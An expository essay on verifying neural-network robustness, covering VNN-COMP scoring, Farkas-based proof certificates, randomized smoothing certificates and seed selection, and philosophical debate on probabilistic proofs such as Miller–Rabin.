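VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A tool that cannot settle a query would therefore gain points on average by claiming a proof whenever its chance of being right exceeds 15 in 16. The organisers also penalise a false proof only if another tool submits a valid counterexample, so false claims can go unpunished where counterexamples are rare or hard to find.

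The 2026 report lists 955 incorrect results for Agate, an unfinished new tool, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals combine false answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Problems with known answers are a better test. Of the competition's 100 Boolean formulas, 50 have a solution and 50 don't. The competition also includes a benchmark modelled on the work of Zhou and colleagues. In 2025, every problem in this benchmark had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues describe any reported proof as a likely bug. The organisers don't yet use known answers for scoring, but they plan to explore doing so.

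### Proof trees and Farkas multipliers

A verifier can produce a proof certificate, which records its reasoning in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. This check can show that a particular proof is correct, whereas testing the verifier can only reveal faults. A fault in the verifier therefore cannot lead to a false certificate unless the checker is faulty too. Developers of general SMT solvers already used this approach because a mature solver is too complex to verify directly.

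*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) brought checkable proofs to neural networks by extending the verifier Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that follows Marabou's search. Each branching point splits one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains numbers that prove no counterexample exists for the combination of cases leading to it.

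A lemma by the mathematician Gyula Farkas guarantees that these numbers exist. If a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution, you can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1.

The two-input network with c = 2.5 needs a tree with three leaves. In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, a1 equals x1 + x2 and a2 equals x1 − x2. A counterexample would have a negative margin, so it would satisfy every constraint in this table:

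| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y + a1 + a2 = 2.5 | −1 | −y − a1 − a2 = −2.5 |
| a1 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 1 | a1 − x1 − x2 = 0 |
| a2 − x1 + x2 = 0 | 1 | a2 − x1 + x2 = 0 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 2 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| y ≤ 0 | 1 | y ≤ 0 |

Adding up the right-hand column cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. This part of the square therefore contains no counterexample. With c = 1.99, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ 0.01, which is true, so a checker would reject the certificate.

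Another person can check the multipliers using only multiplication and addition, without the linear-programming solver needed to find them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives three conditions to check: the multipliers of the inequalities must not be negative, the variables must cancel, and the right-hand sides must add up to less than zero after multiplication. The multipliers of equations can have either sign.

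The leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive works in the same way. The remaining leaf, where the first ReLU is inactive, needs one more step. There a1 is 0, and since z2 = x1 − x2 is at most 2, a2 is also at most 2, which gives y ≥ 0.5. The bound on a2 depends on how a ReLU behaves, so adding up linear constraints cannot produce it. The certificate includes this bound as a lemma, with multipliers that prove z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the rule that derives a2 ≤ 2 from it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

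The checker must also confirm that the tree starts from the right network and property, and that each split covers both cases of a ReLU. Otherwise the tree could omit a case that contains a counterexample, and every remaining leaf would still pass.

### What proofs cost

Marabou's simplex method repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another, and the extended program records the multipliers as it runs. For each variable, it stores one list of multipliers that justifies the current lower limit and another that justifies the current upper limit, and it updates them whenever a limit improves. This takes far less memory than storing a proof of every intermediate limit.

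Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft advisory networks. Marabou proved 113 of them, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than the original verification.

The check failed on 77 leaves in 16 of the 113 proofs, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, proved every one of these leaves in under 20 seconds. All 113 answers were therefore right, although some of the original proofs were not. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of a proof and a slower, more exact solver for the few steps that fail the check.

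The 5.7% figure leaves out some of the overhead, because the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so the checker would not detect an error in that step.

Proof size is a more basic limit. A proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and a method that always produced proofs of polynomial size would show that NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Still, the proof a verifier first produces can be made much shorter. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove learned facts the final argument does not use. The best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

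Simplifying the network can also shorten a proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in progress on certificates with two parts. One part proves the property for a smaller, approximate network, and the other proves that the approximation covers everything the original network can do.

### Checkers that are themselves verified

Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Imarabou, a new version of the checker written in Imandra, a system that uses the same language to write programs and to prove facts about them. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic.

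Other researchers had already proved versions of Farkas's lemma in proof assistants such as Isabelle and Rocq. Desmartin and colleagues proved the version they needed and showed that a contradiction in the linear constraints rules out a counterexample in the network. They call this the certified core. They also proved some facts about how their checker, Imarabou, handles ReLU splits and lemmas, but left a proof of the whole checker to future work. Imarabou is more reliable than the C++ version, but slower as a result.

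Existing checkers can also check some certificates. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a proof format for general SMT solvers, and leaves out all zero multipliers to save space. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format that any solver could use, in which every multiplier is an exact fraction.

Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could in principle supply similar evidence. In a region where z1 ≥ 0, the verifier's β is a Farkas multiplier for that inequality, and the slopes α determine which lines replace the ReLUs. A checker given these numbers could recompute the bound without searching for good values. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework that defines neural networks in the proof language Lean, takes this approach, using a small checker to test the bounds and certificates that untrusted outside solvers export.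 A full version of α,β-CROWN inside Lean is still under development.

VNN-COMP does not yet require proof certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. The 2026 report does not list proof output as a feature of any of the 13 tools, although NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs. The 1,982 proofs credited to α,β-CROWN and the 1,947 credited to Vibecheck, whose code an AI agent wrote, are therefore answers that nobody refuted. With proof certificates, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

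A proof can pass a checker and still be about the wrong statement. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a robustness property for one image can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties. They add that the documentation for ONNX, the network format, describes convolution in one sentence without defining it mathematically. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it, which should stop tools from interpreting the same file differently. Even a perfect checker would miss the rounding faults described in the previous section if it assumes exact real-number arithmetic.

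### Checking a statistical certificate

Checking a smoothing certificate means checking a theorem and a premise. The theorem is the same for every input, and Sun and colleagues have formalized a version of it in Lean. The premise is that the base classifier returns class A with a high enough probability. It has to be checked for each input, and no known short calculation confirms it for a large network. Komendantskaya (2025) notes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that the newer tools with probabilistic guarantees still lack proof certificates.

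The checker therefore has to rely on samples. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies returned A, and CERTIFY reported a radius of 1.145. The developer's run takes 100,100 runs of the network, including the 100 that choose the class. The checker's work depends on the evidence available:

| Evidence | Runs of the network by the checker | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
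| Log of answers, recounted | 0 | Invented answers or selected noise |
| Log of answers, 300 entries rerun | 300 | A few invented answers or selected noise |
| Published seed, full replay | 100,100 | A selected seed |
| Fresh rerun by the checker | 100,000 | Bad luck, with probability at most α |
| Seed from a public source, full replay | 100,100 | Bad luck or unreported attempts |

A log lets the checker recount the answers and recalculate the bound, but the developer could have made the answers up. The checker can detect this by rerunning randomly chosen entries, provided that they are chosen after the checker receives the log. If 2% of the answers are false, 300 reruns will find at least one of them 99.8% of the time. However, including the noise itself makes the log very large. For a full-size ImageNet image, 100,000 noisy copies in 32-bit format take up about 60 gigabytes.

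The developer can store a seed instead of all the noise. A seed is a short number from which a standard program generates the noise, so anyone who has it can repeat the developer's run. Rounding on different hardware may change a few answers. A successful replay shows that the count is right, but it doesn't rule out that the developer tried several seeds and reported the most favorable one.

It can be easy to find a seed that lets a false claim pass every replay. The two-input network with c = 1.99 has a failure rate of 0.25%. To claim a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, a developer needs a seed that produces 2,995 draws without a failure, and about one seed in 1,800 does. A developer who abandons each seed at its first failure would need about 730,000 runs of the network on average, which take almost no time for a network this small.

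Choosing the most favorable of many seeds inflates a smoothing certificate based on 100,000 samples only slightly. Trying 1,000 seeds for one ImageNet image would take about 31 hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, and would typically make the radius less than 1% too large. The danger is greater if the developer knows the seed before training ends, because a network trained on the exact noisy copies that the seed generates could return A on nearly all of them and much less often on new ones.

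A fresh rerun avoids both problems, because the checker draws new noise after receiving the network. The checker uses the developer's certificate only to choose which class and radius to test. If the certificate is false, an independent rerun with α = 0.001 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of confirming the same radius. If an honest developer also used α = 0.001, the chance that a false certificate is issued and then confirmed is at most one in a million.

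A rerun can fail to confirm a true certificate. If the true probability of A is exactly 0.99, a rerun with 100,000 samples gives a radius of 1.145 or more only about half of the time. The other reruns usually fall short by less than 1%. If a radius of 1.0 is enough, a checker needs only about 2,000 fresh samples to confirm it roughly nine times in ten.

### Randomness that nobody chose

A fresh rerun convinces the person who carried it out, but everyone else has to trust that person or pay for another rerun. A public source of randomness lets many people rely on the same run. The source could be a lottery draw or a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. The procedure has four steps:

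1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, the inputs, the settings and the certifying program.
2. The developer names a future output of the public source.
3. When that output appears, a fixed rule combines it with the fingerprint to produce the seed.
4. The developer runs the program once and publishes every result, including abstentions.

The order of the first three steps prevents the developer from choosing the seed or fitting the network to it. But a developer could register 1,000 slightly different networks and publish only the most favourable result, so checkers need a complete list of registrations. The guarantee also depends on the generator that expands the seed into noise. Somebody could alter that generator, as Dahiya and colleagues did.

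A public seed also makes a log of answers more useful, because the seed determines the noise for every entry. If the checker recomputes 300 randomly chosen entries and all of them match the log, the checker can conclude with 99.9% confidence that at most 2.3% of the logged answers are false. Allowing for that many false answers reduces the certified radius from 1.145 to 0.91. If 3,000 entries match, the radius is 1.11.

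For anyone who can run the network, using the developer's log saves little work over a fresh rerun. If 99% of the new samples return A, a rerun with 300 samples gives a radius of 0.86, and one with 3,000 gives 1.06.

Derandomized smoothing uses a fixed set of runs, so there is no random seed to select. A checker who repeats those runs (1,020 in the earlier ℓ1 example) gets the exact probability.

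### What a verified sampler would settle

Researchers could also verify the certifying program itself. Komendantskaya suggests Rocq for formal work on probabilistic certificates because its Mathematical Components library covers substantial parts of probability theory. For CERTIFY, the goal would be a computer-checked proof that the program issues a false certificate with probability at most α if the random bits it receives are fair and independent.

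Such a theorem would guarantee that the program draws noise from the right distribution, does not reuse the samples from which it chose the class, and calculates the Clopper–Pearson limit correctly. If the proof covered the program's actual arithmetic, it would also rule out the floating-point fault that Voráček and Hein found. The theorem would apply to every network and input, so it would need to be proved only once.

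The theorem would not show that the random bits were fair, that the developer ran the program only once, or that the certified network is the one in use. It would limit how often the program issues false certificates, but it would not prove that any particular certificate is true. A Farkas certificate proves its own claim, and anyone can confirm it later without knowing how the verifier found the multipliers or how many attempts it made.

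## Whether a proof justifies more than a very reliable test

A smoothing certificate can have a failure probability of one in a billion, while nobody can say how likely an exact verifier is to contain a bug. So it is unclear whether the verifier's proof gives a better reason to believe that a network is robust than the certificate does. Philosophers of mathematics have debated a similar question since the 1990s, using a test for prime numbers as their main example.

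### The Miller–Rabin test

A whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it evenly, and composite otherwise. Trial division settles the matter by dividing n by every number from 2 to √n, but a 100-digit number could require up to 10⁵⁰ divisions. Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed a much faster test that uses random numbers. For an odd number n, it works as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd, and call that result d.
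2. Pick a random number b from 1 to n − 1, divide b^d by n and keep the remainder.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, b passes. Otherwise, keep squaring the remainder and reducing it by n in the same way, with one squaring fewer than there were halvings in step 1. If n − 1 turns up, b passes.
4. If b does not pass, it is a witness that n is composite. If it passes, try another b.

When n is prime, every b passes the test, so a single b that fails, called a witness, proves that n is composite. Rabin proved in 1980 that when n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible values of b are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes k independent trials with probability at most 4^(−k), which is below one in a trillion for 20 trials.

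For n = 91, which is 7 × 13, n − 1 is 90, so d is 45 and step 3 involves no squaring. Dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves 57, so 2 is a witness. Dividing 10⁴⁵ by 91 leaves 90, so 10 passes. Of the 90 possible values of b, 18 pass, so a random trial has a 20% chance of missing that 91 is composite. Ten trials all miss it about once in ten million attempts.

Your confidence that a number is prime after it passes the test should also depend on how likely it was to be prime beforehand. But each trial it passes divides the odds that it is composite by at least four, so enough trials can overcome any initial doubt. Rabin used 100 trials to identify the 121-digit number 2⁴⁰⁰ − 593 as prime, and other mathematicians later proved that it is.

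### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians readily use such numbers for encryption, but they do not accept a passed test as establishing that a number is prime. The official list of the largest known primes admits only numbers with a deductive proof. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Don Fallis asked whether mathematicians have any epistemic reason for this rule, meaning a reason connected with finding truths and avoiding errors. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he concluded that none of the reasons offered is satisfying.

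Mathematicians accept many imperfect proofs, so a good reason for rejecting Miller–Rabin would have to leave those proofs acceptable. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) gives several examples. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, takes up around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and no one has been able to follow all of it. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer for some of its steps. Kurt Gödel published the second incompleteness theorem with only a sketch of a crucial part of the argument, and a full proof appeared decades later.

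Absolute certainty is too strict a requirement. Journals sometimes retract proofs that referees approved, and anyone who relies on a 10,000-page argument has to allow for mistakes in it.

Requiring some lower degree of certainty doesn't help either, because 15 random trials already reduce the risk of bad luck to less than one in a billion. Fallis argues that Miller–Rabin can even be more reliable than trial division, which mathematicians count as a proof. For a twelve-digit number, trial division can take a million divisions, while 20 random trials take roughly 1,200 multiplications. If one operation in ten million goes wrong, the chance of a mistake is nearly 10% for trial division and about 0.01% for Miller–Rabin, and unlucky random numbers add a negligible risk. Computer scientists found a much faster deductive test in 2002, but Fallis points out that trial division still counts as a proof.

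A more natural reply is that a proof gives certainty provided nobody made a mistake, whereas Miller–Rabin can give a wrong answer even when every calculation is correct. Fallis answers that proofs with missing steps don't give this guarantee. Easwaran adds that it is hard to define a mistake so that the guarantee covers such proofs. If a mistake means drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises, someone could jump straight from the axioms to a theorem with no argument, and the result would still be certain provided the jump was not a mistake.

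The last of Fallis's main candidates is a priori warrant, a justification that doesn't depend on experience. Nobody can hold all the intermediate results of a long proof in mind, so mathematicians store them on paper, blackboards or computers. If a proof can rely on these and still count as a priori, then a run of Miller–Rabin can count as a priori too.

Fallis also considers whether deductive proofs make errors easier to find later. Mathematicians can reread a proof, but they took eleven years to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem. In another case, two groups of topologists claimed results that contradicted each other, and nobody could find the mistake in either proof. Someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can repeat the test with new random numbers, which will very probably expose a composite number at once.

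Some goals would explain the rule, such as never being wrong through bad luck alone. Fallis finds this unsatisfying because it is unclear why bad luck should matter more than the total chance of being wrong. In a mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that leading journals ought to publish results confirmed by such proofs. Paseau (2023) defends the broader view that non-deductive justification is widespread in mathematics and legitimate.

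### Transferability

Easwaran accepts all of Fallis's points for the sake of argument and proposes another property, transferability. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can be convinced by considering its steps alone, without trusting how anyone produced them. Long proofs qualify because experts can check any step, and proofs with gaps qualify if experts can see how to fill them. Computer proofs are a borderline case, which fits the reluctance of some journals to publish them.

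A Miller–Rabin result doesn't qualify. The author can publish the numbers and every calculation, but the reader can't tell from them whether the numbers were chosen at random. An author who wanted to pass off 91 as prime could list 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22. 91 passes the test with all six, and a reader who repeats the calculations will find no mistake. With six randomly chosen numbers, a composite number would pass every test at most about once in 4,000 attempts.

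Everyone could agree to use a standard list of numbers, such as successive digits of π, but then an author could search for a composite number that passes the test with every number on the list. Readers could instead draw their own random numbers. Easwaran replies that they would then be carrying out different steps from the author's, so the author has given them a way to get new evidence instead of an argument. Experimental results are likewise reproducible but not transferable.

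Transferability benefits a community more than an individual. It lets mathematicians check every argument, so they can find old mistakes when standards of rigour change, and it gives no one special authority. Easwaran doesn't claim that mathematicians are right to insist on it. The natural sciences manage without it, and accepting reproducible results would yield far more knowledge, though of slightly lower quality.

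Easwaran also points out that a number that passes the test should be called "probably a prime", where the probability measures how confident someone should be that it is prime. Mathematicians sometimes call such a number "a probable prime", as though they had proved that it has some weaker property than being prime. But 91 is composite however many trials it passes, and having passed is a fact about its history rather than a mathematical property.

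### Objections to transferability

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that readers of ordinary proofs don't repeat the author's exact steps either. If a proof uses the fact that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may check it by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals. A definition of transferability that requires identical steps would rule out most published proofs.

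A looser definition might require only that readers can become convinced by considering what the author wrote. This still prevents them from running their own random trials, and Jackson argues that it begs the question by allowing them to use only deduction. If they may use random trials too, an author can write that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, "as the reader can verify" with Miller–Rabin. Readers can then convince themselves without trusting the author. The author's own random numbers don't matter, because they only record what the author did.

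Jackson is right that nobody has to trust the author. But each reader who runs new trials gets private evidence, and the next reader must either trust it or run more trials. How much this matters depends on how much work a rerun takes and how many people need convincing.

In a 2011 reply to Easwaran, Fallis accepted that mathematicians' goals as a community are essential to explaining their methods, and that his own earlier arguments had considered only the goals of individuals. But he maintained that the collective goals served by transferability don't explain a complete ban on probabilistic proofs.

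Transferability may also be too strict for deductive proofs. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, points out that mathematicians accept some proofs with serious errors if experts can repair them using existing methods. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians corrected them, yet Perelman received credit for the theorem. The original steps alone could not have convinced readers, because some of them were wrong. D'Alessandro suggests a weaker requirement, corrigibility.

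### Correcting a proof over time

*Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) also focuses on correction. Hamami agrees with Fallis that neither method is always more reliable than the other, but finds a difference in what further work can achieve. If a proof has only repairable mistakes, competent mathematicians who repeatedly check and correct it will reach a correct proof after finitely many rounds, and a correct proof guarantees its conclusion. More random trials make an error less likely, but they can't rule it out unless they cover every possibility, which would make the test a deduction.

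Hamami concedes that nobody can be sure every mistake in a proof has been corrected, but notes that the proofs of major results rarely fail after mathematicians have accepted them. When researchers translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check, they nearly always succeed.

The argument assumes that the people checking a proof are fallible but not defective. In Hamami's terms, a fallible checker sometimes misses a mistake, while a defective one misses the same mistake every time. Software can easily be defective in this sense, because a faulty program usually makes the same error whenever it runs on the same input.

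### Lotteries and knowledge

*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (Hamami, *Philosophical Quarterly*, 2022) gives a different reason for treating random tests separately. It starts from the judgement, shared by most philosophers, that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets has excellent evidence that the ticket will lose but does not know that it will. If the holder knew, there would be no reason to keep the ticket until the draw. The judgement is the same even if the lottery might have no winner.

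Suppose an urn's balls are either all white or more than three quarters black. You draw a ball 20 times, putting it back each time, and every ball you draw is white. If you could know from this that all the balls are white, you could deduce, and so know, that the next ball won't be black. But your only evidence about the next ball is statistical, as in the lottery.

The Miller–Rabin test works the same way, with witnesses in place of the black balls. If a pass let someone know that n is prime, it would also let them know that no untested number is a witness. Hamami concludes that a pass lets them know only that n is very probably prime.

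Easwaran had noted that a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test, whereas a ticket holder has the same evidence whether or not the ticket wins. Hamami agrees that this makes the test better evidence but denies that it is enough for knowledge. Someone whose number passed has no sign of whether the test's random numbers were unlucky, and it would be strange if they could come to know that they were not merely by deducing it from the result.

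Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, offers an explanation of why statistics seem inadequate in such cases. Suppose that 100 people, including Joe, attended a concert, and only one of them had bought a ticket. The chance that Joe got in without paying is 99%, yet few people would punish Joe on that basis. They might if a witness reported seeing Joe climb the fence, even though witnesses may well be right less than 99% of the time. The witness could be wrong only if something abnormal had happened, such as a lie or a mistaken identity, whereas Joe could be the ticket holder without anything abnormal having happened, since someone had to be.

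Hamami notes that a composite number can pass Miller–Rabin in this second way. Someone was simply unlucky, and there is nothing further to explain.

### A smoothing certificate as a primality test

Randomized smoothing has the same structure as the Miller–Rabin primality test. With σ = 0.5, if the smoothed classifier g is not robust within a radius of 1.0, the base classifier f must disagree with g on at least 2.3% of noisy copies of the input. These copies correspond to Miller–Rabin's witnesses. The chance that 300 random copies include none of them is at most about 1 in 1,000. Five Miller–Rabin trials give a similar bound on the chance that a composite number passes.

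No such theorem covers random testing of f itself, so even a million random inputs without a failure are weak evidence that f has no adversarial examples.

The parallel is incomplete because a witness proves that a number is composite, while one noisy copy with a different answer doesn't prove that g is fragile. CERTIFY tolerates many such copies and adjusts the radius.

Easwaran's correction about "probable primes" applies directly to smoothing certificates. A certificate with α = 0.001 is evidence that g is robust within the stated radius, not proof that g has a property called "99.9% robustness". A failure rate below 1% is a real property of a network, though.

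The urn argument applies only partly to smoothing. A true certificate doesn't imply what f will return on the next noisy copy, so nothing corresponds to knowing the colour of the next ball. But anyone who knew that the certificate was true could deduce that the run was not an unlucky one that produced a false certificate. If Hamami is right that no one can know this from statistics alone, users of a smoothing certificate know at most that g is very probably robust. Hamami limits the conclusion to knowledge, however, and allows that it may be rational to accept a claim on such evidence.

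### What a verifier's answer transfers

In Easwaran's terms, a smoothing certificate combines a transferable theorem with a non-transferable premise. Readers can check the theorem step by step, but they can't tell from a list of noisy copies whether the copies were drawn at random. A developer could have picked a favourable random seed, just as an author could list only the bases for which the composite number 91 passes a primality test. Jackson's answer is to draw fresh noise, which any reader with access to the network can do.

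Exact verification isn't automatically transferable either. When α,β-CROWN reports only that a network is robust, the reader has to trust a large program that few readers could check. Easwaran would regard rerunning the program as closer to sharing a proof than running a new random test is, because a rerun repeats the same steps. But the answer is still evidence from a process that people believe to be reliable, as the result of a statistical test is.

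Readers can check the steps recorded in a proof certificate without knowing which program produced them. Fallis's reply about missing steps also does not apply to a complete certificate. Such a certificate therefore has a real advantage over a very reliable test, because its conclusion is certain if nobody made a mistake, although the reader must still judge how likely a mistake is.

Transferability therefore doesn't separate deductive certificates from statistical ones. A verifier's unsupported answer is closer in this respect to a smoothing certificate than to a proof that readers can check. Derandomized smoothing, which involves no random draws, is closer to the checkable proof.

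### Chance errors and software faults

Fallis's comparison with trial division suggests the simple rule of trusting whichever method has the smaller total chance of error. Suppose a smoothing certificate has α = 10⁻⁹ and an exact verifier has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that affects the result. By this rule, the smoothing certificate is far more trustworthy.

However, α doesn't cover faults in the certifying program, such as the floating-point error that Voráček and Hein exploited. If s is the chance that such a fault makes the certificate false, the total chance of error can be as high as α + s. With s at one in 10,000, reducing α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion lowers this total from 0.11% to 0.01%, and reducing α further can't bring it below 0.01%.

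Nobody has a reliable figure for s, or for the corresponding risk in an exact verifier. Even if someone checked all 1,982 proofs credited to α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition and found every one true, the rule of three would only support a rate of false proofs below about 0.15%, and only for similar problems. The tests with planted counterexamples don't provide a rate either, because their designers chose problems likely to expose faults.

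Fallis's argument about the number of steps favours smoothing. CERTIFY is a short, simple procedure, while an exact verifier needs correct rules for every type of layer. The average-pooling fault that led α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce false proofs could not have occurred in CERTIFY, because it never calculates bounds for a layer.

Two methods with the same average error rate can fail in very different patterns. The table compares three ways 10,000 certificates might go wrong. The first two rows show the worst case that α allows, in which every claim is false and each run has the stated chance of certifying it.

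| Source of error | Average number of false certificates | Chance of at least one | Chance of more than 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bad luck, 1 in 1,000 each | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.002% |
| Independent bad luck, 1 in a billion each | 0.00001 | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes all of them false | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a single false certificate would be a disaster, the possible software fault is a much smaller risk than independent errors at a rate of one in 1,000. The independent errors are safer if the user can tolerate a few false certificates but not thousands. Lowering α to one in a billion makes smoothing better in both cases, provided that its own software has no fault.

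Each independent rerun of CERTIFY that confirms a certificate makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but rerunning a faulty verifier normally produces the same false proof. In a footnote, Hamami uses a simple model in which repeated checking can make the chance of a mistake as small as one likes. That model fits independent human readers better than copies of one program. Reducing the risk from a fault requires a different method or a separate checker.

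The most important difference is that people can exploit a fault. An attacker can't plan for unlucky noise if the tester draws it after receiving the network. But a supplier who had known about the average-pooling fault could have built a network with the kind of layer that triggered it. The rarity of such layers in ordinary networks would then not have mattered. Murray modified networks to exploit rounding in a similar way. Smoothing has the same weakness wherever its software is faulty. Voráček and Hein showed this with a classifier they designed for known test images.

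On Smith's distinction, a false proof always has an explanation beyond bad luck. Finding that explanation can prevent further errors, as it did with the average-pooling fault, whereas a smoothing certificate that is false through bad luck leaves nothing to correct. This advantage doesn't make false proofs less common, just as Smith's witness may be less reliable than the statistics about the concert.

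Choosing the method with the smaller error probability therefore works only if both probabilities include every source of error and nobody can choose networks that trigger a fault. In practice, reducing α, the probability of a sampling error in smoothing, takes little extra computation. Once α is very low, the choice depends mainly on which method's software is more trustworthy. Smoothing has the simpler program, but exact verification can supply a proof certificate, so the reader has to trust only a small checker. A verifier that supplies only an answer has neither advantage, and the fact that it is deductive is a poor reason to prefer it.

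### Where the analogy with mathematics breaks down

Mathematicians require proof of the results they add to a shared body of knowledge. They often derive new theorems from old ones, so even small risks of error could accumulate. People rarely derive anything else from a robustness certificate for one photograph. They use it to decide whether a system is safe enough to run, so they need to know how likely an error is and what harm it would do.

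Mathematicians themselves are less strict about practical decisions. Fallis quotes David Harel's remark that probabilistic algorithms are good enough for "wealth, health, and survival", though not for the pursuit of absolute mathematical truth. For example, the numbers that protect encrypted messages need only be prime with very high probability. A user who accepts the small risk that such a number is not prime has no obvious reason to reject a smoothing certificate merely because it is statistical.

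Hamami's argument from correction is also weaker for certificates. Twelve referees spent four years checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and mathematicians will benefit from the result indefinitely. A company may replace a network within months, and each new set of weights requires new certificates. Correcting a proof is of little use once the network is out of service, so it has to happen quickly, as when a second solver proved the steps of Marabou's proofs that had failed their check.

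Transferability may matter more for certificates than for theorems. Easwaran values it because it lets mathematicians check one another without relying on anyone's authority. Someone buying a network has more reason to want this, since the seller gains if the buyer accepts a false certificate. The buyer can get similar protection by rerunning the statistical test with fresh noise, but only with access to the network. A regulator who must convince both companies and the public may prefer a record that everyone can check.

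Exact verification and smoothing also usually certify different classifiers. By contrast, trial division and Miller–Rabin both address whether n is prime, so it makes sense to ask which gives the better reason to believe that it is. A more reliable certificate for the smoothed classifier does not replace a proof about the original network if the original network is the one that will run.

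## Whether a statistical certificate of a narrow property counts as verification

One might doubt that a statistical certificate counts as verification because its evidence comes from random samples, or because it covers only whether the classifier's answer stays the same near one input, which is a narrow property. Only the first doubt is specific to statistical certificates. A proof of local robustness covers the same kind of property, so anyone who rejects a smoothing certificate as too narrow must also reject the proof.

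The breadth of a claim and the kind of evidence for it can vary independently. A proof may concern a single photograph, while a road trial gives statistical evidence about a whole self-driving car. Both kinds of evidence can also support the same claim. For the two-input network with c = 1.99, a short calculation proves that the failure rate is below 1%, and testing 300 random inputs without a failure supports the same claim at 95% confidence.

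### What different fields mean by verification

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that reasons about programs mathematically, verification means proof. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe it as formally proving whether a system satisfies a given specification and, if it doesn't, producing a counterexample. For a neural network f, Cordeiro and colleagues define the problem with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The verifier must decide whether

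for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

For local robustness, P requires x to lie within the radius and Q requires the original class to have the highest score. This definition doesn't require P and Q to capture everything that matters about the network, so a proof of a narrow property still counts as verification.

Statistical model checking extends the idea to systems that behave randomly, such as a communication network that loses messages. The specification sets a limit on a probability, for example "at most 1% of runs fail". A program simulates many runs and performs a hypothesis test. The user chooses the maximum probability of each error, accepting a system that breaks the limit or rejecting one that clearly meets it. PROVERO, the threshold test described earlier, applies the same approach to neural networks.

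Many such programs use a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Suppose that a failure rate of 0.5% is acceptable, 1% is not, and each kind of error may occur about 1% of the time. The tester tracks the ratio of the results' likelihood at a 1% failure rate to their likelihood at 0.5%. Each successful run multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.995, and each failure doubles it. The test accepts the system when the ratio falls to 1/99 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 99. If nothing fails, it accepts after 913 runs, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 138 runs. At a true rate of 0.5%, it needs about 2,900 runs on average, roughly half as many as a test with a fixed sample size.

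Computational scientists, who simulate processes such as airflow by solving equations on a grid, use "verification" in another sense. They mean checking that the code solves its equations accurately, and they use "validation" for checking that the equations describe the real process. A typical verification test runs the code on a problem with a known solution. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, and a smaller improvement suggests a bug. Nobody can check an image classifier's answers this way, because no equation defines its task. The nearest equivalent is to check that the running program computes the function its weights define, since rounding can make the two differ.

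### How standards classify proofs and tests

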